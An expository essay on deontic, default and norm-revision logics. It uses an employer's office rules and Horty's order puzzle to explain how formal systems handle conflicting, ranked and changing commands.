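# Deontic, default and norm-revision logics for conflicting and changing commands

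## What are commands, rules and obligations in a formal system?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from the ancient Greek *déon*, meaning what is binding or proper. Logicians, legal theorists and computer scientists use it, along with some related theories, to study bodies of commands, such as a country's statutes, the access policy of a computer network, or the instructions an employer leaves with an assistant. Such commands cause problems because two of them can conflict, so that nobody can obey both, and because whoever issued them can add, cancel or temporarily suspend some.

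Several formal frameworks deal with conflicting and changing commands. Some deontic logics allow obligations to conflict. In default logic, a rule applies unless something in the case prevents it. Formal argumentation determines which conclusions survive when the reasons for them conflict. The theory of contraction and revision describes how to remove an item from a set so that it no longer follows from what remains, or add one while keeping the set consistent. Computer policy languages resolve conflicts by a fixed procedure. Each framework assumes a view of what a command is and how a duty follows from it. Logicians took decades to develop the view that many of them now hold.

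### Why a command is neither true nor false

Logicians usually call an argument valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "Close the window" is neither true nor false, so by this definition it cannot be a premise or a conclusion. Yet people seem to infer commands from other commands. If someone orders you to open a door that you must first unlock, the order seems to cover unlocking it too. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out this puzzle, now called Jørgensen's dilemma, in the 1930s.

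Hansen explains in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* that commands are denied a truth value because of what people use them for. A description that doesn't match the world is false and ought to be corrected, whereas an order that doesn't match the world still stands, and the person who received it did wrong. Georges Kalinowski objected that people do say things like "it is true that slander is prohibited". Hansen replies that Kalinowski has confused truth with validity, the recognition of a norm in a certain society, and adds that Kalinowski himself exempted imperatives in the strict sense. Others have argued that every command contains an assertion, roughly "I want you to do this", which can be true. That seems right, but only more information follows from the assertion, not an order. Hansen compares this to a signpost reading "Frankfurt/Main", from which a traveller can infer that there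 must be another Frankfurt somewhere, although the sign does not point there.

Walter Dubislav proposed a way round Jørgensen's dilemma, and Jørgensen himself endorsed it. The method takes the sentence describing the world in which people obey the command, reasons from it in the usual way, and turns the conclusion back into a command. It correctly derives "Cain shall not kill Abel" from "thou shalt not kill", but it can give wrong results when factual premises are added. Hansen gives the case of a person who must support their aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. The method then yields a command to rob somebody, which does not seem to follow.

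The command "John, leave the room!" has no truth value. If a bystander reports the situation by saying "John ought to leave the room", that sentence is true if someone with authority gave John the order and false if nobody did. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) distinguish the bystander's sentence, which they call a normative statement, from the norm itself. We can apply logic to such statements without claiming that the order is true.

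A rule, or norm, is a conditional command of the form "if A holds, do B". An obligation is what someone must do in a particular situation under the rules in force. Deriving an obligation from a rule whose condition holds is called detachment. For example, an employer's rule that an assistant must answer clients' letters the day they arrive is still in force on a Sunday when no post comes, but it creates no obligation that day. An obligation can therefore disappear either because the situation has changed or because someone has withdrawn the rule.

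### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system in the field, has obligations but no rules. It adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic, and Op reads "it is obligatory that p". The same operator defines prohibition and permission. p is forbidden if O¬p holds (¬ means "not"), and permissible if O¬p does not hold. The truth conditions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable from a given world if everything obligatory in the given world happens in it. Op is true at a world exactly when p is true in every world acceptable from that world.

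The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a version of standard deontic logic with two main axioms. The first, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), means that if a conditional and its first half are both obligatory, so is its second half. The second, Op → ¬O¬p, rules out being obliged both to do something and not to do it. It holds because the semantics guarantees at least one acceptable world, and p cannot be both true and false there. Standard deontic logic therefore does not allow two commands to conflict.

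The traditional system has another limitation that matters as much for commands that change. If an assistant must reply to a letter today, the formula Or records the duty but not the rule or rules that produced it. The formula therefore does not help to determine whether the duty would survive if the employer cancelled one of those rules. Pigozzi and van der Torre regard this absence of explicit norms as perhaps the most striking feature of the system.

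### Rules as pairs

A different approach represents the rules themselves. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) write a rule as an ordered pair (a, x), read as "if a holds, x is to be done". Although a and x are sentences with truth values, the pair is not a sentence, so it is neither true nor false and cannot be negated or joined to another pair with "or". *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) still uses this notation with the same reading.

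Detachment takes three steps. Start with a set of facts A and a set of rules G. First, add to the facts everything that follows from them by classical logic; the usual symbol for the enlarged set is Cn(A). Then go through the rules and collect the second member of every pair whose first member is in Cn(A). Finally, add whatever follows logically from what you have collected. In one line:

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

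The result is the set of obligations that the rules produce in a given situation. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) uses the rule that anyone who travels by metro must have a valid ticket. If you are travelling by metro, the rule produces an obligation to have a ticket. It does not produce an obligation to travel by metro, because facts in this system do not become duties merely by being facts. Logic plays a modest part, and Makinson and van der Torre describe it as a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the rules' input and unpacks their output.

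### Four office rules

Suppose an employer leaves an assistant these four rules:

- R1: if a client writes, reply that day.
- R2: if a message concerns a contract, do not reply that day.
- R3: if a client writes, open a file.
- R4: if a file is to be opened, copy the lawyer.

Let c stand for "a client writes", k for "the message concerns a contract", r for "the assistant replies that day", f for "the assistant opens a file" and l for "the assistant copies the lawyer". The rules are the pairs (c, r), (k, ¬r), (c, f) and (f, l).

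On Monday a client writes to ask about parking. The only fact is c. R1 and R3 have c as their condition, so the assistant must reply that day and must open a file. R2 does not apply because the message has nothing to do with a contract. R4 does not apply either, because its condition is f, which the assistant ought to bring about but which is not yet a fact. By the three steps above, the assistant therefore has no duty to copy the lawyer.

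That duty can arise in two ways. If the assistant opens the file, f becomes a fact and R4 yields l, which logicians call factual detachment. In deontic detachment, an obligation already derived can satisfy the condition of another rule, so duties can be chained. Makinson and van der Torre define four output operations, two of which allow chaining through a rule they call cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y), where ∧ means "and". R4, which is (f, l), applies whenever a file is opened, so it also applies when a client writes and a file is opened, which gives (c ∧ f, l). Combining this with R3, which is (c, f), gives (c, l). With chaining, then, the assistant must copy the lawyer as soon as the client writes.

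The English wording of R4 ("is to be opened") suggests that the employer wants this. The pair (f, l) does not preserve that hint, so whoever formalizes the rules has to choose the operation.

Pigozzi and van der Torre report a dispute over whether chaining is sound in general. One view is that a rule has no bearing until its condition is actually the case. The other is that someone who must do x, and must do y once x is done, has to do both. The difficulty arises when the agent fails at the first step. In Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell them, while factual detachment gives him a duty not to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody can accept both kinds without restriction.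 In the office, chaining would require an assistant who never opened the file to copy the lawyer anyway, about a file that does not exist. An employer might want that as a safeguard, or might find it absurd. Chaining looks safest where the assistant is about to carry out the first duty anyway, and Pigozzi and van der Torre mention a similar restriction, to cases where the agent ought to act at once and not just eventually.

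### Base and closure

The base is the four rules as the employer issued them. The closure is the base together with every rule that it implies. Written as a pair, a rule (a, x) belongs to the closure if the base produces the obligation x when a is the only fact. The closure of the office rules contains "if a client writes, reply that day and open a file", "if a client writes and it is raining, reply that day", and endless others. Whether it contains "if a client writes, copy the lawyer" depends on whether rules can be chained, so the closure is not defined until we settle how rules combine. In law, *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the rules that an authority has explicitly promulgated with those that these rules entail, and links the status of entailed rules to an old debate about whether reason or authority determines what the law is.

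*Norm-system revision* treats a code as a closure under input/output logic. But two bases with the same closure can behave differently when a rule is removed. Suppose the employer had merged R1 and R3 into a single rule, "if a client writes, reply that day and open a file". The assistant's duties on Monday would be the same. If the employer later cancelled the duty to reply, though, striking out R1 would leave the duty to open a file intact, while striking out the merged rule would remove both.

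Makinson and van der Torre find the same dependence on wording when rules conflict. In their example, one rule says a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, and a second says that if there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign. The cottage has a dog. If the ban is a single rule, their method for restoring consistency drops it and leaves a duty to put up the fence and the sign. If the ban is two rules, one against fences and one against dogs, the method produces two alternative answers, one of which forbids the fence. They leave open whether this sensitivity is a virtue or a vice.

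### Rules that clash and rules that change

On Tuesday a client writes about a contract. Now c and k are both facts, so R1 requires a reply that day and R2 forbids it. The three steps of detachment can't resolve the conflict, because they put both r and ¬r into the same set. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the assistant would have a duty to do everything.

On Wednesday the employer says, "You needn't copy the lawyer any more just because a client has written." No single rule in the base states that duty. If duties chain, it follows from R3 and R4 together, so the assistant must give up or amend one of them to remove it. Giving up R3 would end the duty to open a file when a client writes, while giving up R4 would end the duty to copy the lawyer even on files opened for other reasons. The employer's sentence does not determine which rule to change.

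The two problems are connected because a new rule often conflicts with existing ones. Maranhão and colleagues describe how, in law, a rule that is inconsistent with earlier rules may repeal some of them without naming any, which lawyers call implicit derogation. If the employer issued R2 a month after R1, R2 may have repealed part of R1, or both may stand, with a conflict to resolve each time a client writes about a contract.

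Both problems arise for any agent that keeps one principal's standing rules. A principal is the person whose instructions the agent follows, and a standing rule, unlike an order for a single occasion, is meant to apply until someone changes it. The agent may be a human assistant or an AI system that carries instructions over from one task to the next.

Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century, and Ernst Mally published a symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926. Most deontic logicians nevertheless date the field from Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), which remarked that logicians had "hardly at all" treated the deontic concepts. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, credit him with essentially founding the discipline. In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) addressed both conflict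 and change in regulations. They put a partial ordering on the regulations in a code, so that some rank above others. They used this ordering to pick out a single result when a derogation (the removal of a rule) could leave several different remainders, and to resolve contradictions hidden in the code. They proved that, for a finite inconsistent code, removing something and then choosing among the remainders can achieve exactly what resolving the contradiction by rank can.

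## What follows when two commands cannot both be obeyed?

In a normative conflict, an agent ought to do several things and can do each of them, but cannot do them all. *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (Goble, 2013) gives the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also ought to attend an important committee meeting at the same time. The office assistant faced a conflict on Tuesday, when a client's letter about a contract produced both Or (from R1) and O¬r (from R2). Such conflicts seem common, but standard deontic logic implies that they never happen.

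### Why standard deontic logic rules out conflict

In the assistant's case one axiom is enough: Op → ¬O¬p, which logicians call axiom D, makes Or and O¬r contradictory.

Ada's case needs one more step, because going to the circus and attending the meeting are two different acts. That step is inheritance, the rule that if A is obligatory and makes B unavoidable, then B is obligatory too. Going to the circus makes missing the meeting unavoidable, so Ada ought to miss it. She also ought to attend it, and D rules out having both obligations.

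Another argument reaches the same result without D, using aggregation, (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B): if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both. Aggregation implies that Ada ought to be in two places at once, but if "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to do the impossible. To block both arguments, a logic that allows conflicts must give up or restrict at least one of D and inheritance, and at least one of aggregation and "ought implies can".

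### Deontic explosion

In 1962 E. J. Lemmon proposed dropping "ought implies can", which means dropping D too. Both arguments then fail, but aggregation and inheritance still hold without restriction. Together they have the disastrous consequence that, once two commands conflict, any sentence b ought to be true, even "the assistant shreds the client's papers".

1. Or, from R1.
2. O¬r, from R2.
3. O(r ∧ ¬r), from 1 and 2 by aggregation.
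4. r ∧ ¬r entails b, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.
5. O(r ∧ ¬r) → Ob, from 4 by inheritance.
6. Ob, from 3 and 5.

A single conflict makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion. The possible-worlds semantics gives the same result. No world contains both r and ¬r, so Or and O¬r can both be true only where there are no acceptable worlds. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the acceptable worlds, and so every sentence is obligatory.

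An employer who gives two incompatible orders has made a mistake but has not ordered anyone to shred papers. Logicians have tried to stop the derivation at line 3, 4 or 5.

### The Smith argument

Any logic can avoid explosion if it is weak enough, so a second test must check whether it is too weak. John Horty popularized one such test, which Goble traces back through Bas van Fraassen to Robert Stalnaker. It checks whether the logic validates the following argument. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service. Smith ought not to fight in the army. So Smith ought to perform alternative national service.

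The conclusion seems obviously right, and the two premises do not conflict. Standard deontic logic derives it using the same two principles that produced the explosion. It first combines the premises into O((fight ∨ serve) ∧ ¬fight), where ∨ means "or". The formula inside the outer brackets entails "serve", so inheritance gives O(serve).

A logic with full inheritance can't simply add the Smith pattern (from O(A ∨ B) and O¬A, infer OB) as a rule either. Since r entails r ∨ b, inheritance takes us from Or to O(r ∨ b), an obligation to reply or shred the papers. If we add O¬r, the Smith pattern gives an obligation to shred them. This inference has the same form as Smith's, but only Smith's looks like good reasoning. Presumably Smith had a legal choice between fighting and serving. Nobody gave the assistant a choice between replying and shredding, and the obligation to do one or the other is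 only a weakened version of the order to reply, which another order contradicts.

### Giving up aggregation

Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that deontic logic must abandon aggregation, which he called agglomeration, to accommodate real moral conflicts. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, reports that Mathieu Beirlaen largely agrees but finds this solution "too crude" and would modify the rule instead. Without aggregation, line 3 of the derivation does not follow. The remaining logic, often called minimal deontic logic and named P by Goble, keeps inheritance. It must also keep "ought implies can", because otherwise a single obligation to do something impossible would bring the explosion back.

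Van Fraassen's *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973) contains two accounts that help explain what is lost. In the simpler one, as Goble presents it, A is obligatory if some order can be obeyed, but not without A being true. R1 gives Or and R2 gives O¬r, but no single order gives both, so there is no explosion. Unfortunately, no single order requires Smith to serve, so the Smith argument fails.

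A defender of P could reply that this hardly matters, because if Smith does everything he ought to do, he will perform alternative service anyway. Horty answers that a deontic logic should also describe the agent's situation. Suppose that anyone who ought to perform alternative service ought to enrol in a training programme. We can then conclude that Smith ought to enrol only if we can conclude that he ought to perform alternative service.

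Van Fraassen's more complex account, which Horty and Jörg Hansen later developed, lets orders be combined. A is obligatory if some set of orders that can all be obeyed together entails A. Whether to require instead that every largest such set entails A is a separate choice. Smith can obey both of his orders, and together they require service. R1 and R2 can't both be obeyed, so nothing follows from the pair about shredding papers.

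However, this account does not make the Smith argument valid in general. Goble's counterexample is a code containing the orders "fight" and "do not fight". Smith ought to fight or serve, because that follows from the first order, and he ought not to fight, because of the second. Both premises are true, but the conclusion that he ought to serve is false, because no set of orders that he can obey together requires it. The inference is safe only if somebody directly ordered both "fight or serve" and "do not fight".

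An assistant who kept only a list of current obligations could not tell whether service was required, because the list would contain "fight or serve" and "do not fight" in both cases. To find out, the assistant needs the base, which is the set of orders as they were issued. For the same reason, an obligation the assistant has derived can't always be added to the premises, as a proved theorem can in mathematics. Goble leaves open whether reasoning about norms should be limited in this way.

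### Restricting aggregation

A natural compromise is to combine two obligations only when both can be fulfilled. Smith can avoid fighting and still satisfy "fight or serve", so his argument goes through, while r and ¬r are never combined. But the explosion returns by another route:

1. Or, so O(r ∨ b) by inheritance.
2. O¬r, so O(¬r ∨ b) by inheritance.
3. If b is possible, r ∨ b and ¬r ∨ b can both be true, so O((r ∨ b) ∧ (¬r ∨ b)) by the restricted rule.
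4. (r ∨ b) ∧ (¬r ∨ b) is equivalent to b, so Ob.

Now only possible things become obligatory, but shredding the papers is perfectly possible.

Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan respond with a two-phase logic in which you first combine compatible obligations and only then derive what the combinations entail. The Smith argument follows this order, but the derivation above breaks it by weakening the obligations before combining them.

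Goble finds the restriction suspiciously ad hoc, since whether a conclusion follows from some premises should not depend on how we derive it. But he also shows that the two-phase logic gives exactly the same conclusions as van Fraassen's pooling account when the premises are the orders themselves. That seems to me a decent justification for the restriction for commands, because we should combine what somebody ordered, not the weaker statements that a reader has derived from it.

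### Restricting inheritance

Goble's earlier proposal largely keeps aggregation but restricts inheritance. If A entails B, then OB follows from OA only if A is permitted, meaning that O¬A does not hold. When the client writes about a contract, R2 forbids a reply, so r is not permitted and O(r ∨ b) doesn't follow from Or. The original derivation therefore fails at line 5. This logic counts every logical truth as obligatory, including ¬(r ∧ ¬r), so r ∧ ¬r is not permitted and no other obligation follows from O(r ∧ ¬r) by inheritance.

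Smith's premises combine into an obligation to serve and not to fight. An obligation to serve follows from this only if we add the premise that the combination is permitted. Goble treats that premise as implicit in the original story, which is reasonable when nothing in the story forbids the combination.

His next example is harder for the restricted rule. Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service. He also ought not to pay federal taxes but to volunteer to help the homeless. The two demands conflict over taxes, but it seems that he should still register and still volunteer. The restricted rule can't derive both of these duties. If the first demand is permitted, everything it entails is obligatory, including the negation of the second demand. The second demand is then not permitted, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

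This could easily happen in an office. Suppose the employer had merged R1 and R3 into "if a client writes, reply that day and open a file", and had written R2 as "if a message concerns a contract, do not reply that day, and copy the lawyer". When a client writes about a contract, the assistant can no longer derive both the duty to open the file and the duty to copy the lawyer, although the employer said nothing against either. Goble now concedes that these logics have "a strong air of the ad hoc" and says he was more optimistic about them when he introduced them.

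### How the logics compare

The table follows Goble's assessment. "Roberts" means the inference that Roberts ought to register and ought to volunteer.

| Logic | Allows conflict | Avoids explosion | Smith | Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Standard logic without D | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimal deontic logic (no aggregation) | yes | yes | no | yes |
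| Aggregation of compatible obligations only | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Inheritance from permitted obligations only | yes | yes | yes, with an added premise | no |
| Van Fraassen's pooled orders | yes | yes | yes, if both premises are direct orders | yes |
| Paraconsistent deontic logic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adaptive logic with provisional aggregation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Paraconsistent logics reject line 4 of the derivation, the principle that a contradiction entails everything. They also have to reject the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", so the Smith argument is no longer valid in them. Their defenders can recover the argument by reading "or" in a special sense or by adding premises, but both are complicated ways to justify such a simple inference.

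The adaptive logic in the last row applies aggregation provisionally and withdraws the result if it depends on an obligation that turns out to be in conflict. It passes every test here, but Goble is still uneasy about it because it treats conflicts as abnormal, and he considers them "a simple fact of life". If Smith also learns that he ought not to serve, the logic withdraws the conclusion that he ought to serve, whereas Goble would say that Smith now has another conflict.

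### Are the conflicts genuine?

Some philosophers would say that this repair work is unnecessary because an agent's real obligations never conflict. The debate is mostly about moral dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a dilemma is required to do each of two actions and can do either but not both, so the agent seems condemned to moral failure. Many readers find a well-known case from Plato too easy to resolve to count as a dilemma, since protecting people from harm clearly matters more than returning something borrowed.

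*Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015) presents arguments for and against the possibility of moral dilemmas. The argument against is that dilemmas lead to a contradiction when combined with "ought implies can" and aggregation, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. The argument for is that guilt is appropriate only if you ought to have acted otherwise, and in some hard choices guilt seems appropriate whatever you do. I find the argument from guilt less secure than it looks, because regret would also be appropriate in such cases, and regret does not imply that you did anything wrong.

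Those who deny genuine conflict still have to explain why it seems so common. Different senses of "ought" explain some apparent conflicts, as when the law requires one thing and morality another, but a single code can also make incompatible demands. A more popular explanation distinguishes prima facie obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed, from the obligation that remains when everything has been considered. On this view, only prima facie obligations can conflict. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink 1994) applies this even to insoluble conflicts, in which neither prima facie obligation outweighs the other, and concludes that the agent's only remaining obligation is to satisfy one or the other. Ada ought to go to the circus or the meeting, and does nothing wrong if she goes to either.

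### When the conflict lies in one person's commands

Much of this dispute disappears when the conflict is between one person's orders. Whether morality can make incompatible demands is a hard question, but an employer obviously can make them. Employers forget what they said last month, or write two sensible rules without foreseeing a letter to which both apply. They can even order something impossible. So Goble finds that an operator meaning "this was directly commanded" obeys neither D nor "ought implies can". The arguments against dilemmas show at most that the assistant has no conflicting obligations once everything has been considered, which can be true even if the employer's orders conflict.

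Brink's answer is also less useful here. For Ada, "the circus or the meeting" at least rules out staying at home. For the assistant, the corresponding obligation is to reply that day or not to reply that day, which it will fulfil whatever it does. Two directly contradictory orders give no guidance on that point unless something else, such as a priority between the rules, favours one of them.

Goble distinguishes resolving a conflict, where one obligation takes priority, from escaping it by changing the circumstances or the rules. Ada could escape hers by resigning from her committee. The assistant can consult the employer, who has the authority to withdraw either order and probably knows what R2 was for. In a moral dilemma, usually nobody can cancel one of the requirements.

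If the employer can't be reached, van Fraassen's pooling account at least keeps the conflict from affecting other obligations. The assistant has an obligation to reply, an obligation not to reply and, from R3, an obligation to open a file. It can open the file while the question of the reply is still unsettled.

Both rules can stay in force despite the clash. *The Varieties of Permission* (Hansson, 2013) describes a legal code that lets employers hire and fire as they please, to which parliament adds a right not to suffer discrimination on grounds of gender or ethnic origin. The two provisions are bound to conflict in some cases. Legal systems typically keep both and settle each conflict as it arises, so which provision prevails may vary with the situation. Similarly, even if R2 prevails whenever a client writes about a contract, R1 still requires a same-day reply to a client who asks about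 parking.

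## How does a ranking of rules decide which command to follow?

When a client writes about a contract, R1 requires a reply that day and R2 forbids one. If the employer has ranked R2 above R1, the assistant clearly should not reply. Logicians needed several attempts to define a general method that gives such answers, and they still disagree about cases in which obeying one command makes another apply.

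### Reiter's default logic

Raymond Reiter introduced default logic in 1980 to formalize reasoning from assumptions that can have exceptions. The classic example is the assumption that birds can fly. If you know only that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that Tweety can fly, but you should withdraw that conclusion when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this withdrawal, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

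Reiter wrote a default as A : C / B, meaning that if you believe A, and C is consistent with your beliefs, you should also believe B. Andersen and Rendsvig's *Believing in Default Rules* concentrates on normal defaults, in which C and B are equivalent, so the rule becomes "if A, conclude B, unless you believe ¬B". Reiter designed his logic for beliefs, but commands fit the same form. R1 becomes "if a client writes, reply that day, unless something rules out replying".

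Two defaults can block each other, so the same facts may support several extensions, or acceptable sets of conclusions. To test whether a set E is an extension:

1. Start with the facts and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Find each default whose condition you have reached. Add its conclusion, unless E contains the negation of that conclusion.
3. Add whatever now follows logically, and repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.
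4. E is an extension if you have ended up with exactly E.

You guess the answer, use it to decide which defaults to block, and check whether the remaining defaults produce the same answer.

On Tuesday the facts are c (a client has written) and k (the message concerns a contract). One guess is that the assistant replies (r), opens a file (f) and copies the lawyer (l). The guess contains r, which blocks R2. R1 then yields r, R3 yields f and R4 yields l, so the guess is an extension. Guessing ¬r instead of r blocks R1 and gives a second extension. The assistant opens the file and copies the lawyer in both, because default logic lets the conclusion of one rule satisfy the condition of another. Neither extension contains a contradiction, which is an improvement on simple detachment, but Reiter's definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

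### Adding priorities

John Horty adds a ranking to the defaults. Andersen and Rendsvig set out his definitions, which describe a default's status relative to a scenario, a set of defaults that the agent might act on.

- A default is *triggered* if the facts, together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario, entail its condition.
- It is *conflicted* if the same facts and conclusions entail the negation of its own conclusion.
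- It is *defeated* if some triggered default ranks above it and has a conclusion that, given the facts, contradicts its own.

A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it.

A scenario can be stable even though it contains a conclusion that nothing else supports. For example, the default "if p, conclude p" triggers itself once it is in a scenario. Horty therefore also requires that the agent can build up the scenario step by step from the facts alone. A stable scenario that can be built this way is called proper. The facts, the scenario's conclusions and everything that follows from them together form an extension.

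Suppose R2 ranks above R1. On Tuesday the scenario {R2, R3, R4} is proper. R1 is triggered, but R2 defeats it. The alternative {R1, R3, R4} isn't even stable. R2 is conflicted in that scenario, because R1 commits the assistant to replying, but R2 is still triggered and so defeats R1. A higher-ranked default can thus defeat a lower one without belonging to the scenario. On Monday nothing triggers R2, so it can't defeat R1.

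Horty doesn't require the ranking to compare every pair of defaults. He argues that some pairs are incommensurable and others are equally important, so several extensions may remain after ranking.

### Why conditions make ranking difficult

Ranking is fairly easy to apply when all the commands are unconditional. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, recommends a method that Gerhard Brewka published in 1989. You go down the list from the highest-ranked command and accept each one if you can satisfy it along with those already accepted. If the ranking leaves some pairs uncompared, you repeat this for every complete order that fits the ranking.

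In Hansen's example a mother asks you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your sister wants no spinach, and your father wants no cucumbers. The mother and the sister both rank above the father. Whichever of their requests you take first, you end up buying cucumbers and disappointing your father. (Hansen's formula gives this result, although his explanation of it mixes up the vegetables.)

This method has to account for the conditions attached to commands. An order to wear boots whenever you leave the house doesn't conflict with an order to keep them off whenever you stay in, because the two never apply at the same time. Ranking only the commands whose conditions hold avoids treating such orders as conflicting. But carrying out one command can make another's condition true, and then the result depends on when you consult the ranking.

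### The order puzzle

Horty's order puzzle illustrates this difficulty. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders from three officers. The Captain orders him to turn the heating on in winter. The Major orders him to keep the window shut in winter. The Colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. The Colonel outranks the Major, who outranks the Captain.

Let w stand for "it is winter", h for "the heating is on" and o for "the window is open". The orders are (w, h) from the Captain, (w, ¬o) from the Major and (h, o) from the Colonel. It is winter, and the heating is off. O'Reilly can comply with any two of the orders but not all three, and the literature contains an argument for disobeying each officer.

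### Heating on, window shut

In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) use the name Greedy for the method that, at each step, applies the highest-ranked applicable order that doesn't cause a contradiction. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because the heating isn't on. The Major ranks higher, so O'Reilly must keep the window shut. The Captain's order comes next, so O'Reilly must also turn the heating on. The Colonel's order to open the window now applies, but it contradicts the Major's, so the method skips it. The result is {h, ¬o}.

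The best defence of this answer is that a chain of rules is only as strong as its weakest link. O'Reilly has a reason to open the window only because the Captain wants the heating on. A reason that depends on a Captain's order shouldn't override a direct order from a Major. Liao and colleagues prove that this weakest-link principle gives exactly the same results as Greedy when the ranking compares every pair of rules.

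That explains why the window should stay shut, but not why O'Reilly should then turn on the heating. If he does, he disobeys the Colonel, the most senior officer, when he could have obeyed both senior officers by leaving the heating off. The answer also changes once he acts on it. After he turns the heating on, h is a fact, and if he applies the same method again, the Colonel's order comes first and he must open the window.

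### Heating on, window open

The next method, which Liao and colleagues call Reduction, resembles Reiter's test for an extension. Hansen traces it to a 1999 article by Brewka and Thomas Eiter. You guess the final set of obligations, keep every order whose condition holds given the facts and the guess, and delete the conditions from those orders. Then you apply them from highest-ranked to lowest and check whether the result matches the guess.

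Under the guess {h, o}, all three orders apply, because it is winter and the guess includes the heating. Without their conditions, the orders are "open the window" (Colonel), "keep the window shut" (Major) and "turn the heating on" (Captain). The Colonel's order comes first and excludes the Major's, and the Captain's is then added. The result is {h, o}, so the guess is correct. The guess {h, ¬o} makes the same three orders apply and so also produces {h, o}, which doesn't match. The guess {¬o} fails too, because the Captain's order still applies and adds h, which the guess lacks.

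Horty's definitions give the same answer. The scenario containing the Captain's and the Colonel's orders is proper, and the one containing the Captain's and the Major's is not, because the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's. The scenario containing only the Major's order isn't stable either, because the Captain's order is triggered and nothing contradicts it.

*Defaults with Priorities* (Horty 2007) also gives an independent argument, which Hansen quotes. O'Reilly will be court-martialled if he disobeys an order, unless obeying it would have involved disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns on the heating and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and his excuse is that obeying the Major would have meant disobeying the Colonel.

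Hansen accepts the principle but thinks Horty applies it at the wrong time. Before O'Reilly touches the heating, he can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. The two orders clash only because he then obeys the Captain. Hansen argues that if a junior officer's order forces you to break a senior officer's order, the junior officer's order is the one you have an excuse to disobey. He and Horty therefore disagree about whether turning on the heating "involves" disobeying the Major. Horty thinks it doesn't, since the Captain said nothing about the window. Hansen thinks it does, because the Colonel's order then requires O'Reilly to open the window.

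Hansen also raises two formal problems for this method. Without the Captain's order, O'Reilly would have to keep the window shut, as the Major wants. Adding the Captain's order ends O'Reilly's duty to obey the Major, even though it ranks lowest of the three. It seems odd that a junior officer can have this effect by ordering something else.

Sometimes no guess works. Suppose your doctor says that if you go out, you must wear a scarf. Your friends, who rank lower, ask you to go out without one, and your aunt, who ranks lowest, asks for a letter. If you plan to do as your friends ask, the doctor's order applies and overrides their request. If you drop their request, you no longer plan to go out, so the doctor's order doesn't apply and nothing overrides the request. No set of obligations therefore passes the test. Hansen first concludes that you needn't write to your aunt, and later that everything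 is obligatory. Only the second conclusion follows from his definition, under which an act is obligatory if every acceptable set requires it. When there are no acceptable sets, this is trivially true of every act. Either way, the conflict over the scarf affects whether you must write the letter, which is unrelated. The same thing happens under Horty's definitions, and Andersen and Rendsvig report that he discusses theories without extensions but doesn't give a solution.

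### Window shut, Captain disobeyed

Hansen's own method, which Liao and colleagues call Optimization, also starts with the highest-ranked order. At each step it checks whether O'Reilly can still avoid violating any of the orders accepted so far. O'Reilly can avoid violating a conditional order by making sure its condition never holds, so for this check Hansen treats "if a, do x" as "either a is false or x is true".

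1. The Colonel's order becomes "the heating is off or the window is open". O'Reilly can comply, so he accepts it.
2. The Major's order becomes "it is not winter or the window is shut". Since it is winter, the window must be shut. This is compatible with the Colonel's order as long as the heating is off.
3. The Captain's order becomes "it is not winter or the heating is on". Given the two accepted orders, this is impossible, so O'Reilly rejects it.

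He then works out his obligations from the accepted orders in the usual way. It is winter, so the Major's order applies, but the heating is off, so the Colonel's doesn't. His only obligation is to keep the window shut.

O'Reilly has no obligation to leave the heating off, because Hansen doesn't want conditional commands to work in reverse. "If the police stop you, show your driving licence" shouldn't give someone without a licence a duty to avoid being stopped. But Hansen suggests defining an act as permissible only if the agent can do it without violating some preferred set of orders. O'Reilly can't turn on the heating without violating the Colonel's order or the Major's, so he isn't permitted to turn it on, although he has no duty to leave it off. In standard deontic logic this combination is impossible, because whatever isn't forbidden is permissible. Hansen thinks some vagueness of this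 kind may be appropriate, but leaves the question to further study.

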